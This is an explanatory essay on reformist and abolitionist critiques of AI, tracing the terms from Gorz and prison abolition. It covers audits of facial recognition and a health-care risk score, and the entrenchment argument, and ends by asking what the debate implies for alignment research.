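# Reformist and abolitionist critiques of AI, and what they imply for alignment research

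## Where the distinction between reform and abolition comes from

Reformist and abolitionist critiques of artificial intelligence differ over what to do about AI systems that harm people. Reformists hold that changing a harmful system's data, model, rules of use or human oversight can usually make it acceptable. Abolitionists hold that people should refuse or dismantle some or all AI systems, because repair leaves the main harm in place. In this debate, repair means any change meant to reduce the harm from a system that stays in use. Refusal is a decision by builders, users or affected people not to build, use or submit to a system. Withdrawal is an organisation's or government's decision to stop building or using one.

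Suppose a company sorts job applications with a program that marks women down. A reformist would correct the training data and test the program again. An abolitionist might say that the company should not use a machine to rank people at all, even if the ranking were fair.

The dispute matters to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend or in keeping with human values. Most of this research improves systems that stay in use, so an abolitionist critique of repair applies to it too. In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers adjust the model toward the preferred ones. Some developers also write down principles and train the model to follow them, often using another model to rate how well each answer complies. Evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour before and after release. Interpretability researchers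 study a model's internal computations to find out how it arrives at its outputs.

Both camps borrowed their vocabulary. It comes from an argument among European socialists in the 1960s, by way of the movement against prisons.

### Gorz and Mathiesen

The French social theorist André Gorz set out the contrast in *Strategy for Labor* (1964; English translation 1967). He disagreed with social democrats, who thought elections and parliamentary deals could cure the harms of capitalism. He disagreed just as much with leaders on the French left who would not fight for immediate improvements because they feared that more comfortable workers would lose interest in revolution. *André Gorz and the Path Between Reform and Revolution* (Engler and Engler, 2021) quotes him calling this fear "fossilized thinking".

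Gorz divided reforms by where they start. A reformist reform fits its goals to what is practicable within the existing system, while a non-reformist reform starts from human needs, "not in terms of what can be, but what should be", and works back to a step that people can fight for now. Engler and Engler find his definition ambiguous beyond this point, but they draw three further criteria from his writing. The demand must belong to a longer plan, people must win it by their own action, and once in force it must shift power toward ordinary people. By the second criterion, a raise of a dollar an hour won through a bitter strike differs from the same raise given as a gift by the employer. Gorz's model case was workers' control over production.

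The same measure can fall on either side of Gorz's line. He would count a programme to build 500,000 homes as anti-capitalist if the state expropriated the landowners and built the homes as a public service, but otherwise it could be "neo-capitalist". He also thought that any gain, even from a well-chosen reform, could lose its content over time unless the movement followed it with a new offensive. He accepted that risk because he saw no other way forward.

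Gorz's fear is now usually discussed as entrenchment, in which a repaired system gains legitimacy, funding or users and becomes harder to remove. Engler and Engler describe how this happens to movements. Supporters stop campaigning after a partial win, politicians take the credit, and the best organisers take jobs administering the reform.

Thomas Mathiesen, a Norwegian sociologist of law and co-founder of the prison-reform association KROM, made a similar distinction in prison policy in the 1970s. He called a reform positive if it adds something to the prison system and gives it a new source of legitimacy, and negative if it removes a part the system more or less depends on. Norway's abolition of forced labour was a negative reform. Mathiesen conceded that it probably softened public criticism, and so helped the system a little, but it gave the authorities no new achievement to show. As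 a rule of thumb, he added, a removal that officials themselves push for eagerly probably conceals a positive reform.

In *The Abolitionist Stance*, a talk he gave in London in 2008, Mathiesen credited the end of forced labour and of the youth prison with a major drop in incarceration in Norway. He did not expect prisons themselves to be abolished in his time. He saw abolition as a stance, the habit of saying no when insiders call some part of a system necessary. He observed that people who criticise a prison's security regime are told that public opinion requires it, and that an abolitionist can answer that public opinion changes. He doubted that anyone should take this stance toward everything.

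Mathiesen's test is easier to apply than Gorz's, because the change itself usually shows whether it removes a part or adds one. Gorz's test depends on who demanded a reform, how they won it and what they intend to do next, which an outsider often cannot know.

### Four questions about a police reform

In 2007 Ruth Wilson Gilmore, a geographer and prison abolitionist, called for non-reformist reforms of the prison system. The LPE Project, a forum for scholars of law and political economy, quotes her as wanting changes that "unravel rather than widen" the net of social control. In this usage, a non-reformist reform is a partial change meant to shrink a system's power or reach, while an ordinary reform improves the system and keeps it going.

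Gorz wanted non-reformist reforms to restrict the powers of the state or capital and to extend popular power. Akbar (2023), in *Non-Reformist Reforms and Struggles over Life, Death, and Democracy*, keeps both requirements, arguing that such reforms should undermine the prevailing order and build democratic power. The practical tests that activists use tend to check only whether a reform shrinks the power of existing institutions, leaving out whether it extends popular power.

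There are many such tests, since Gorz left so much open. Groups that adopt his idea often write their own lists of questions for judging a proposal, according to Democracy Uprising's *Making Our Demands Both Practical and Visionary*. Critical Resistance, an American prison-abolition organisation that formed in 1997, asks four things about any reform of the police:

- Does it reduce funding to the police?
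- Does it challenge the notion that police increase safety?
- Does it reduce the tools, tactics and technology that police have at their disposal?
- Does it reduce the scale of policing?

Body cameras, which officers wear to record their encounters with the public, fail all four criteria. Buying them increases police budgets. Supporters present them as a way to hold officers accountable, which strengthens the idea that policing makes people safe if officers do it properly. They also give police another tool, one that increases surveillance. On scale, Critical Resistance disputes the assumption that police who avoid excessive force are less threatening, arguing that officers can switch the cameras off and that the footage often lacks the effect residents wanted or is used for surveillance.

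By contrast, Critical Resistance counts it as an abolitionist step when a city withdraws its police from military-style training and weapons expos. The city can then spend the money on other services. It also disputes the claim that residents need officers with counter-terrorism skills, cuts off one way police acquire new weapons and tactics, and keeps the force from extending its reach into daily life.

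Some of the body-camera answers are better supported than others. Anyone can check the answers about funding and tools against a budget or an equipment list. Showing that cameras strengthen a belief about policing would take surveys, and the organisation's chart includes none. The answer about scale mostly addresses a different question, whether cameras work. None of the four questions is about whether a reform spares people injury. Even if cameras halved the number of people officers beat, they would still cost money, add a tool and support the idea that police can do the job well.

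Abolitionists reply by pointing to the record of past reforms. Critical Resistance points out that people have organised for more than fifty years for civilian review boards with the power to take tools and tactics away from the police, and no such board has ever existed. Akbar (2020), in *An Abolitionist Horizon for (Police) Reform*, argues more broadly that diverse hiring, bias training, review boards and prosecutions have left police violence in place because the core problem is the footprint, power, resources and legitimacy of the police. If so, a reform that brings the police more money and public trust strengthens the cause of the harm. Akbar still considers reform one essential strategy among several, provided that it shrinks the role of the police.

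### Fryer's objections

Daniel Fryer, who teaches law and philosophy at the University of Michigan, shares many of the movement's aims but thinks this distinction damages it. In *Reforming Abolition*, Fryer (2025) first objects that the distinction replaces one elusive term, abolition, with another. His example is cash bail, the American practice of making defendants pay to stay out of jail until trial. Ending it looks non-reformist because it attacks pretrial detention, but also reformist because it may make imprisonment after a conviction seem more legitimate. Fryer takes a second example from Akbar's own work, in which one member of a coalition supports a five per cent cut to a police budget as a step toward having no police, while another supports the same cut in the hope that a smaller force will win back public trust.

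A few unclear cases don't invalidate a distinction that sorts others well, and Morgan, in *Abolition in the Interstices*, calls the framework invaluable to prison abolitionists. But bail is an important case. Fryer argues more generally that anything short of complete elimination could lend legitimacy to what remains, much as Mathiesen said of forced labour. A test based on legitimacy alone would therefore reject nearly every partial measure. The questions about money, tools and scale are less vulnerable to this objection.

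Fryer also objects that abolitionists turn down reforms that help people who are suffering now. Some opposed commuting death sentences to life without parole. Gilmore opposed Proposition 47, a California measure that reclassified certain felonies as misdemeanours, because it reinforced the idea that some people deserve prison. Within three years, the measure had led to the resentencing and release of almost 4,700 people. Fryer finds it hard to see why anyone should withhold such relief for a goal that many abolitionists admit they may never reach.

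Abolitionists again answer that reform entrenches the system. The organiser Mariame Kaba says that commuted sentences make it less likely that people will get out. This is implicitly a claim about quantities. Let *h* be the harm that a reform prevents, *H* the further harm that abolition would prevent, and *d* the amount by which the reform lowers the chance of abolition. If only harm matters, refusing the reform makes sense when *d* × *H* is greater than *h*. For Proposition 47, *h* includes thousands of early releases that people could count, but estimates of *d* are guesses.

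Fryer's remaining objection is that *d* can be negative, meaning that accepting a reform brings abolition closer. He argues that progressive causes win by mobilising people, and that an ordinary reform can create solidarity among the worst-off and draw them into the larger fight. Gorz likewise valued partial victories for the confidence they gave workers. The direction of the effect probably varies from one reform to the next, and it can't be inferred from the label "reformist".

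Fryer also asks how abolitionists decide which institutions must go and which may stay, a question that applies well to technology. Many abolitionists condemn police and prisons for their racist history but propose to reform the courts or use the Constitution, which have a similar history. Fryer thinks the movement needs consistent criteria. He would look for them in the reasons for wanting abolition rather than in the end state, partly because libertarians who want the state to spend less can share the end state without sharing any of the reasons.

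### How the vocabulary reached AI

Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton University, brought abolition into the study of technology with *Race After Technology* (2019), whose subtitle is *Abolitionist Tools for the New Jim Code*. The phrase plays on Jim Crow, the laws that once segregated the American South. Benjamin uses it for new technologies that reproduce existing inequities but are promoted as more objective or progressive than the discrimination of an earlier time. She contrasts Appolition, an app that turned its users' spare change into bail money, with Promise, a start-up whose app offered to monitor people after their release. Both kept people out of jail, but Promise did so by extending supervision outside it, and Benjamin regards it as an instance of the New Jim Code.

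Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, brought Gorz's own distinction into data science. In *Data Science as Political Action*, an essay he later revised, Green (2018) judges that the solutions data scientists propose are "almost entirely reformist reforms". He attributes this to their method of working toward accuracy and efficiency, which both take an institution's existing goals as given. Data scientists who work this way can build a model that helps a court or a welfare office do its present job better, but they never ask whether that is the right job.

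Green compares the field's strategy to a greedy algorithm, which always takes the best available next step. A hiker who only ever walks uphill will stop on the nearest hilltop, which may be far lower than the highest one. Green says data scientists would not trust such a method on a complex optimisation problem and should not trust it in politics. He gives the example of cash bail, which could be replaced with an algorithm that scores defendants or ended along with pretrial detention. He wants people to compare an algorithm with the other available reforms, because almost any improvement looks worth having when compared only with the status quo.

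Green classes the end of bail and pretrial detention as a non-reformist reform, while Fryer uses the end of cash bail to argue that no one can classify such changes with certainty. They differ partly because Green's proposal goes further, ending pretrial detention as well as cash bail. But they also disagree about whether judging a reform requires an ideal. Green believes that people can judge small steps only against a picture of the society they want. Fryer answers abolitionists who reason this way that knowing what is better does not require knowing what is best. Fryer seems right about relief that has no later downside, since nobody needs a theory of the perfect court to prefer fewer wrongful detentions. Green has the stronger argument when two steps lead to different places, though he then mostly needs a forecast of where each one leads, which an ideal can't supply.

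Green, who did much to bring Gorz into the field, is an abolitionist about pretrial detention but close to a reformist about data science. He does not want to stop data science, and he expects practitioners to keep their technical skills and choose different problems.

### What an abolitionist wants to abolish

Fryer traces much of the confusion about prison abolition to differences over its "scope and site", meaning how much should be abolished and where. The same confusion occurs in arguments about AI, where a call for abolition can have at least four scopes.

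- **One system.** A city should stop using the particular program that ranks its housing applicants. The complaint may concern that program's errors, and then a good repair answers it.
- **A class of systems.** Nobody should use any tool of a certain kind for a certain job. In July 2018, Green reports, more than 100 advocacy groups asked jurisdictions to release most accused people before trial without using risk assessment instruments at all. A more accurate instrument would not meet that demand.
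- **All AI.** Jonnie Penn's article "A Call to Decomputerize" points this way. It appeared in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue that Green edited and that also carries his own essay. Penn's complaint is that the pursuit of digital automation systematically extracts human labour, which would count against accurate systems as much as faulty ones.
- **The industry behind AI.** The target is the set of companies, data centres, investors and working conditions that produce the systems. Someone can hold this view and have no quarrel with a given model, if other people owned and ran it.

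Most disputes between reformists and abolitionists depend on which of these each side means. For example, one person calls for an end to face recognition, meaning police cameras in the street, and another replies that it unlocks a phone without hurting anyone. Both can be right, because the first person means a class of uses and the second means the technique. Scope also determines whether a measure counts as reform or abolition. A court that gives up a scoring program abolishes one system and reforms itself, which is why Fryer can say that nearly every abolitionist wants to reform something.

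The evidence needed also depends on the scope of the objection. Alignment researchers who make a chatbot more truthful address complaints about its falsehoods, but not objections to automated advice in a certain setting or to the power of the company that sells it. Conversely, evidence that every attempt to repair one system failed is weak support for dismantling an industry. A halt stops the development of more capable AI, usually until a stated condition is met. It fits none of the four scopes neatly because it can leave every existing system in use.

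## How repair by audit works: facial recognition and a health-care algorithm

The reformist position is most convincing when someone has found a specific fault, changed the system, and measured the result. Auditors and developers do this in a cycle of noticing a harm, measuring it separately for each group of people, tracing it to a cause, changing the system, and measuring again.

Software suits this procedure better than most institutions do. An auditor can run a thousand faces through a program, wait for the developer to change it, and run the same thousand again. A police officer or a hospital clerk can't be retested this way because they would remember the first round. Reformists can therefore argue that a biased program is often easier to correct than the biased people who did the job before it.

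The cycle depends on four assumptions. A developer must be able to remove the fault while preserving the system's purpose. Someone must be able to measure the fault, and the system's owner must act on the measurement. The repaired system must also do better than whatever would probably replace it if the organisation withdrew it, whether a person, a simpler rule or another system.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

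The best-known audit of this sort, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested how well programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, classify faces in photographs as male or female. In two standard test collections, 79.6 and 86.2 per cent of the people had lighter skin, so a program could fail on most dark faces and still score well overall. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and graded skin type on a scale that dermatologists use.

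Splitting the results by both sex and skin type showed that the programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

All three companies released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the new versions on the same photographs in August 2018.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error in August 2018 |
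|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |

Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's program misclassified 31.37 per cent of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.50 per cent. This suggests that public naming prompted the repairs, since the companies that hadn't been named were still selling products about as bad as the named companies' had been in the first audit. Without earlier measurements, though, we can't tell whether Amazon and Kairos had improved too. The second audit also reused the first one's photographs, so some of the named companies' improvement may have come from tuning their programs to that test.

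Even so, the case supports three of the four assumptions. Failing on dark-skinned women was not part of the programs' purpose, the auditors could easily measure the failure from outside, and the owners acted. Acting was also in their interest, because the new versions made fewer errors overall. The audit did not address the remaining assumption, since it did not examine what customers used these programs for or what they would have done without them.

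### Current results for face matching

Police want to identify people, which is a different task from guessing their sex. A matching program compares a photograph with a database of known faces and gives each pair a similarity score. The user sets a threshold, and the program returns only the faces that score above it. A false positive occurs when the program returns a face for someone who isn't in the database.

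The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-matching programs that developers submit. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (updated December 2025) gives examples of programs with very different gaps between groups. In one program, the false-positive rate for East Asian women is about 200 times the rate for East European women. In another, the rate for West African women is about 19 times the East European rate. In a third, no group's rate is more than three times as high.

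NIST warns that these ratios depend partly on the database, because a larger group offers more chances of a false match. Its test database held about 94,000 East Asian women and 28,000 East European women. If false matches rise roughly in proportion to group size, that imbalance would explain a gap of about three or four times, and the program would account for most of the 200-fold gap.

Different errors also have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes many missed matches to poor photography, such as underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people. False positive rates differ between groups even when the pictures are excellent, which can happen when developers train a program on too few faces from some groups. Better lighting would reduce missed matches but do little about false positives.

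The spread between programs is good evidence for the reformist view of separability. If some developers can keep the gap small, a large gap is not inherent in matching faces. But a buyer still has to choose a good program and keep it up to date. Grother, who works on NIST's tests, lists the use of a legacy algorithm as a risk, and the British police were running one. Their national database used version 5.5 of Cognitec's program when version 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec says its later versions greatly reduced the bias.

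### What the British police did about a known bias

Police forces run about 25,000 searches a month on this database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). They compare stills from sources such as security cameras and doorbells with some 19 million police photographs of people in custody. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results of a government-commissioned test. The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers in a database of about 180,000 custody images, sometimes with the volunteer's reference photograph in it and sometimes without.

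| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, white people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |

Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminates all the false positives, at least on these photographs, but the program also loses some true matches, more in some racial groups than in others. At that setting it found 97.9 per cent of the Asian volunteers, 91.3 per cent of the white ones and 86.9 per cent of the Black ones.

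Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, which draws on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, reports that police chiefs tried this repair and then undid it. The chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold for a match. They reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent.

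The fall from 56 to 14 per cent is much steeper than the laboratory's figures would predict. Real crime footage is often blurred or badly lit, so true matches probably score lower than they did in the test. Some of the lost leads must also have been false ones, which the police were better off without. The percentages don't show how many of the lost leads were true and how many were false.

The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use. According to the Home Office's summary, the program at the police setting finds the right person over 99 per cent of the time when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's figures, that rate is consistent with a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, at which at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who is not in the database would return somebody else.

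The assumption that the owner will act looks much weaker here than in the Gender Shades case. The software companies' repair improved their product, but this repair took away something the police valued. Outsiders could not apply pressure either, because few knew about the bias. The UK's data protection regulator learned of it only in the week before its public response, which called the delay "disappointing" (ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025)).

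Owners do sometimes act to their own disadvantage. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live facial recognition, which scans passers-by in real time, after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks.

A better program may remove the trade-off. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) evaluates the replacement the Home Office has bought. Across a range of thresholds, the program found every volunteer in the database and returned no false positives for any group. The test used the same photographs as before, most of them clear, so performance on poor footage is still uncertain. Gaps between groups also reappeared outside that range. At a much stricter setting, the program found 95.3 per cent of Black men and 90.2 per cent of Black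 women.

The Home Office expected the replacement to become operational in 2026. In November 2026, it promised the replacement to forces "from next year" (*Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026), more than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias. In the same announcement, it proposed compulsory independent bias testing and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. Such a law would make repair less dependent on the owner's goodwill.

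### What a better matcher leaves alone

While they waited, the authorities relied on a repair to the rules of use. Trained staff were supposed to check every match and look for other evidence before acting, and police reissued guidance reminding them of this, according to the Home Office's summary. In November 2026 the police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence, and some acted on matches without enough further enquiry. These findings come from Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises coverage in The Guardian.

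Police had reported no wrongful arrests from the national database by November 2025, but Webster, who writes about criminal justice, links this type of search to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests by March 2026. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

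Some unfairness arises before the program runs. In South Wales, police officers can photograph a person with a phone and search for the face. People from ethnic minorities made up 24 per cent of those officers chose to scan in 2025, against about 7 per cent of the population and 11 per cent of arrests, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). The force scanned only 271 people, and the figures don't show why officers chose them. But even a program that matched faces perfectly would not remove the disparity. A reformist can still propose repairs, such as stricter rules on when officers may scan someone, but these would change police practice rather than the program.

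The National Physical Laboratory found something similar in a simulation of the national database. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37 per cent of the falsely matched people when police searched for equal numbers from each group, but 9 per cent when the searches followed actual arrest figures. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people police search for can matter more than the program's bias.

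The number of false matches depends on the number of searches as well as the error rate. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that searches of the national database rose from nearly 20,000 in 2021 to 85,000 in 2022, after an upgrade to the program. With that many more searches, false matches would increase unless the upgrade cut the error rate by more than three-quarters. An audit that reports only error rates would miss the effect of the extra searches, and critics who think accurate facial recognition is worse than the faulty kind would object to the growth in searches itself.

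### The health-spending algorithm

In the health-care case, the developers had designed the program to predict the wrong thing. American hospitals use risk scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used score at a large academic hospital, using records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically flagged anyone with a score in the top 3 per cent for its care-management programme.

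The program did not take race as an input. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, about equally well for Black and white patients. An auditor who checked only those predictions would have found little wrong.

The bias came from using cost as a stand-in for medical need. Spending depends on how ill people are, but also on how easily they can get treatment and how doctors treat them. Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs each year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to reach the same score. At the cut-off for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

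Obermeyer and colleagues simulated the effect by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. In the simulation, the Black share of the selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The researchers then tried a repair that a developer could make in practice. They kept the patient data but changed the label, the quantity a program learns to predict. They trained one version on total cost and another on the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group in the cost version and 26.7 per cent in the chronic-conditions version. The second figure is well below the simulation's 46.5 per cent because the simulation matched patients on their actual illnesses, while the retrained program had to predict them.

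The manufacturer confirmed the problem on its own data from about 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the company tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

This experiment used stored records. The paper describes a continuing collaboration with the manufacturer to improve the product, but it does not report that any hospital had adopted the new label, and it could not yet show whether more Black patients received care as a result. The manufacturer cooperated, but the case does not confirm that it put a repair into use.

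The health-care case supports separability more strongly if the programme's purpose was to find the people who most needed help. Cost was a convenient substitute for need, and a developer could replace it. But hospitals and insurers also run these programmes to save money. If a buyer mainly wants to avoid expensive patients' bills, predicted cost is close to what the buyer wants to measure, and changing the label means persuading the buyer to adopt a different aim.

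The researchers could measure the bias because they had medical records as well as scores, which outside auditors rarely get. But the records include only diagnosed conditions, so if Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the study understated the bias and the new label kept some of it.

### The comparison with a substitute

Neither case includes a thorough test of whether the repaired system beats its likely substitute, but the hospital study comes closer. Doctors could use their own judgement about whom to enrol. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the doctors' choices corrected a small part of the score's bias, far less than a score trained on a better label would have. That favours repair over leaving the biased score in place and trusting doctors to compensate. The study doesn't show how doctors would choose without a score, or how well a simple count of each patient's chronic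 conditions would work.

Without face matching on the police database, police would probably rely on public appeals or officers who recognise a face, or make no identification at all. Those methods produce mistakes too, and the laboratory tests did not compare them with the matching program. The Home Office cites a trial of fixed live cameras in Croydon, south London, which led to 173 arrests while recorded crime fell by 10.5 per cent from the year before. But a fall in one area cannot show how much the cameras contributed, and live cameras do a different job from the database. A more useful trial would give similar cases to detectives with and without the matching program, then count the correct identifications and the innocent people who came under suspicion in each group.

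## Arguments for refusing a system instead of repairing it

A trial would show whether a face-matching program helps detectives identify more suspects correctly, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks police shouldn't search millions of faces at all. People make at least five different arguments for such refusals, and the argument they choose limits what they can ask for. Most of the arguments support refusing one system or a class of uses, and only the argument about concentrated power extends to AI as a whole.

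### When the purpose is the harm

Some systems do harm by working well, so a repair that makes them more accurate or more even-handed helps them do more harm. The premises of this argument are that the wrong lies in the system's purpose or basic operation, and that the proposed repair leaves that purpose or operation unchanged.

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) makes the point with a satirical research paper. A fictional company turns old people into food. Its program scores people's social connections from their messages and social media, identifies those who look over 60 in photographs, and sends drones to collect anyone who is both old and has a low score. The paper, written as if by helpful consultants, audits the program for fairness, accountability and transparency.

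They find the program biased because it selects 44.6 per cent of white cisgender men (men who are not transgender) to be killed, but 11.2 per cent of African-American cisgender women. The company's engineers make it fair by adding data from 3,000 more people. The rate for white cisgender men doesn't change, but every other group's rate rises, so the program kills more people and all the rates lie between 41 and 57 per cent. For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object. For transparency, it lists the variables behind the decision.

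The satire shows by counterexample that a system can pass all three checks and still be an atrocity, so passing them is not enough. Its imaginary critics complain that the company is "making people into sausage", whether an algorithm or a human runs the machine. But a counterexample can't show that any real system resembles this one, so a reformist can accept the argument and still repair a hospital's risk score.

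Keyes and Hutson returned to the satire seven years later, with new co-authors, in *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026). The company now sells a language model that chooses victims according to each community's values. The paper satirizes pluralistic alignment, which tries to make models reflect the differing values of many groups. Customers pick or upload a written constitution, a benchmark of 4,000 scenarios tests whether the model follows it, and a model that passes gets a certificate. The company measures success by how closely the share of immigrants or dissidents it kills matches the share the community wanted. It discards complaints as outliers and replaces them with machine-generated survey answers.

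According to a note in the paper, its claim is only that treating values as a technical problem may not be enough, not that all alignment work is evil. The satire works best against aligning a model to whatever the customer wants. Developers who train a model to refuse certain requests from anyone can answer it, although someone must still decide which requests the model should refuse.

To justify refusing a real system, a critic has to show that its ordinary operation is wrong even when it succeeds. da Hora (2026) attempts this for facial recognition in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*. A typical program starts with a surveillance image of about two million pixel values. It finds a face, marks five points on it, warps it into a standard pose and compresses the result into 512 numbers, which it compares with a stored set.

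The complaint is about the authority that institutions give to a system's output, which equal error rates across groups would not change. When Detroit police showed Robert Williams a picture of a suspect, he said it was someone else, and an officer replied, "The computer says it's you." Da Hora calls this computational epistemicide, extending Sueli Carneiro's account of how societies deny Black people the authority to say who they are.

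Williams's case is an awkward example for refusing a system instead of repairing it, because the match was wrong and a better program might have spared him. The argument depends on cases in which the program is right and the result is still bad. If police used a program to identify everyone at a lawful protest, for example, a more accurate one would do more damage.

Da Hora treats measurement as violence when institutions make people submit their faces to get welfare, cross a border or avoid suspicion, on terms those people did not choose. A phone that unlocks by recognizing its owner's face takes the same kind of measurements without forcing anyone, so her argument best supports refusing a class of uses. She applies it more widely, to predictive policing, credit scoring and automated hiring. The humanities scholars covered in *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a literature review, tend to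 be more selective. Seven of the studies defend "ethical refusal", the view that some technologies, such as surveillance systems, cannot be made fair. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act already bans certain practices outright because they conflict with human dignity and equality.

Defenders of facial recognition point to missing children and violent criminals. Da Hora accepts that such cases are real, but argues that institutions use them to justify a permanent infrastructure covering whole populations, though most people are neither missing nor suspected of a crime. She suggests replacing face scans with credentials that people hold themselves and choose when to show, identification by members of a person's community, and public services that require no biometrics. But a credential also represents a person, and it differs from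 a face scan mainly in who controls it. Since a law can change who controls a system, her position is closer to reform than she acknowledges.

The most practical reply to refusal is harm reduction, the argument that if an institution will carry on regardless, careful people should take part and make it less cruel. American architects have had this dispute over prisons. Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) describes a campaign that Raphael Sperry launched in 2003, despite the objection that less scrupulous designers would take the work. The campaign succeeded in 2020, when the American Institute of Architects forbade its members to design execution chambers or units for long-term solitary confinement. Harm reduction is least persuasive where no version of a thing would be acceptable, and more persuasive where purposes are mixed, as they are for most AI systems. A police database,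 for example, can help catch a burglar or track a protester.

### Whether repair entrenches the system

A critic can accept that a repair reduces harm and still oppose it because they expect the repaired system to last longer and spread further. In da Hora's words, "improvement can become entrenchment", because an institution that can call its program more accurate has a reason to use it in more places. This argument justifies refusing the repair only if the system would still do serious harm afterwards and the reduced chance of removing it outweighs the good the repair does.

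Jack Bandy's *Fixing to Die*, published in Real Life, describes how Amazon added encryption to its Ring cameras and Google planned to target advertisements at small groups instead of individuals. Both companies responded to a complaint about privacy but kept the business that caused it. Bandy also objects to treating each scandal as an isolated incident, because doing so suggests that the product is fine when it operates normally.

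A bias audit is a good test of the argument because it is the standard reformist tool. Suppose an outside laboratory audits a police face-matching program. The table applies the four questions that Critical Resistance asks about police reforms to this audit.

| Question | If the audit finds serious bias | If it finds little bias |
|---|---|---|
| Does it reduce funding? | No, and the force may buy a better program | No |
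| Does it challenge the belief that the system makes people safer? | Yes, at least until a repair | No, it strengthens the belief |
| Does it reduce the tools police have? | Only if the force stops using the program | No |
| Does it reduce the scale of use? | Only if the force restricts its searches | No, and it may justify more searches |

Body cameras failed all four questions. An audit does slightly better because its result can go against the owner, but whether it leads to any reduction depends on how the owner responds. In Britain, the Home Office responded by buying a better matching program, while Essex Police paused its live cameras. An audit could pass the questions about tools and scale more reliably if a rule set in advance required the force to stop using any program whose error rates exceed a limit.

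Some people who build auditing tools share part of the worry. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) presents a method for finding bias in language models with few queries, so that journalists and small organisations can afford to check them. It also warns that companies might audit themselves only on measures where they do well, or use the method to give false reassurance.

The earlier comparison between *d* × *H* and *h* limits the entrenchment argument, because a repair cannot lower the chance of abolition below zero. If a system has a 2 per cent chance of being withdrawn, *d* is at most 0.02, and refusing the repair makes sense only if abolition would prevent more than 50 times as much further harm as the repair would. The argument is therefore strongest when a campaign is close to removing the system, and weak when nobody expects the owner to give it up. Abolitionists can reply that campaigns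 raise the chance of abolition partly by refusing repairs, which is probably sometimes true.

Audits may also help remove systems. According to Prospect, more than 20 American cities and states had banned or restricted police use of facial recognition by 2023, though some later reversed the decision. Published error rates probably helped the campaigners, but we cannot tell how much from the number of bans.

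### What bias research leaves unasked

Researchers, journalists and regulators have limited time. If they spend it on making a system fair, they may never ask whether anyone should build it. In *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Powles and Nissenbaum (2018) consider this the most dangerous effect of focusing on bias.

Powles and Nissenbaum connect two common claims about AI, that it is inevitable and that it is biased. They call a company's admission of bias a "strategic concession", even though it seems to confess a serious fault. The admission gives engineers something to work on, and everyone who joins in accepts that the system is coming. Because bias has social causes that engineers can't remove, the work never ends. Each small gain in fairness then counts as a victory, even if it only changes which people the system harms.

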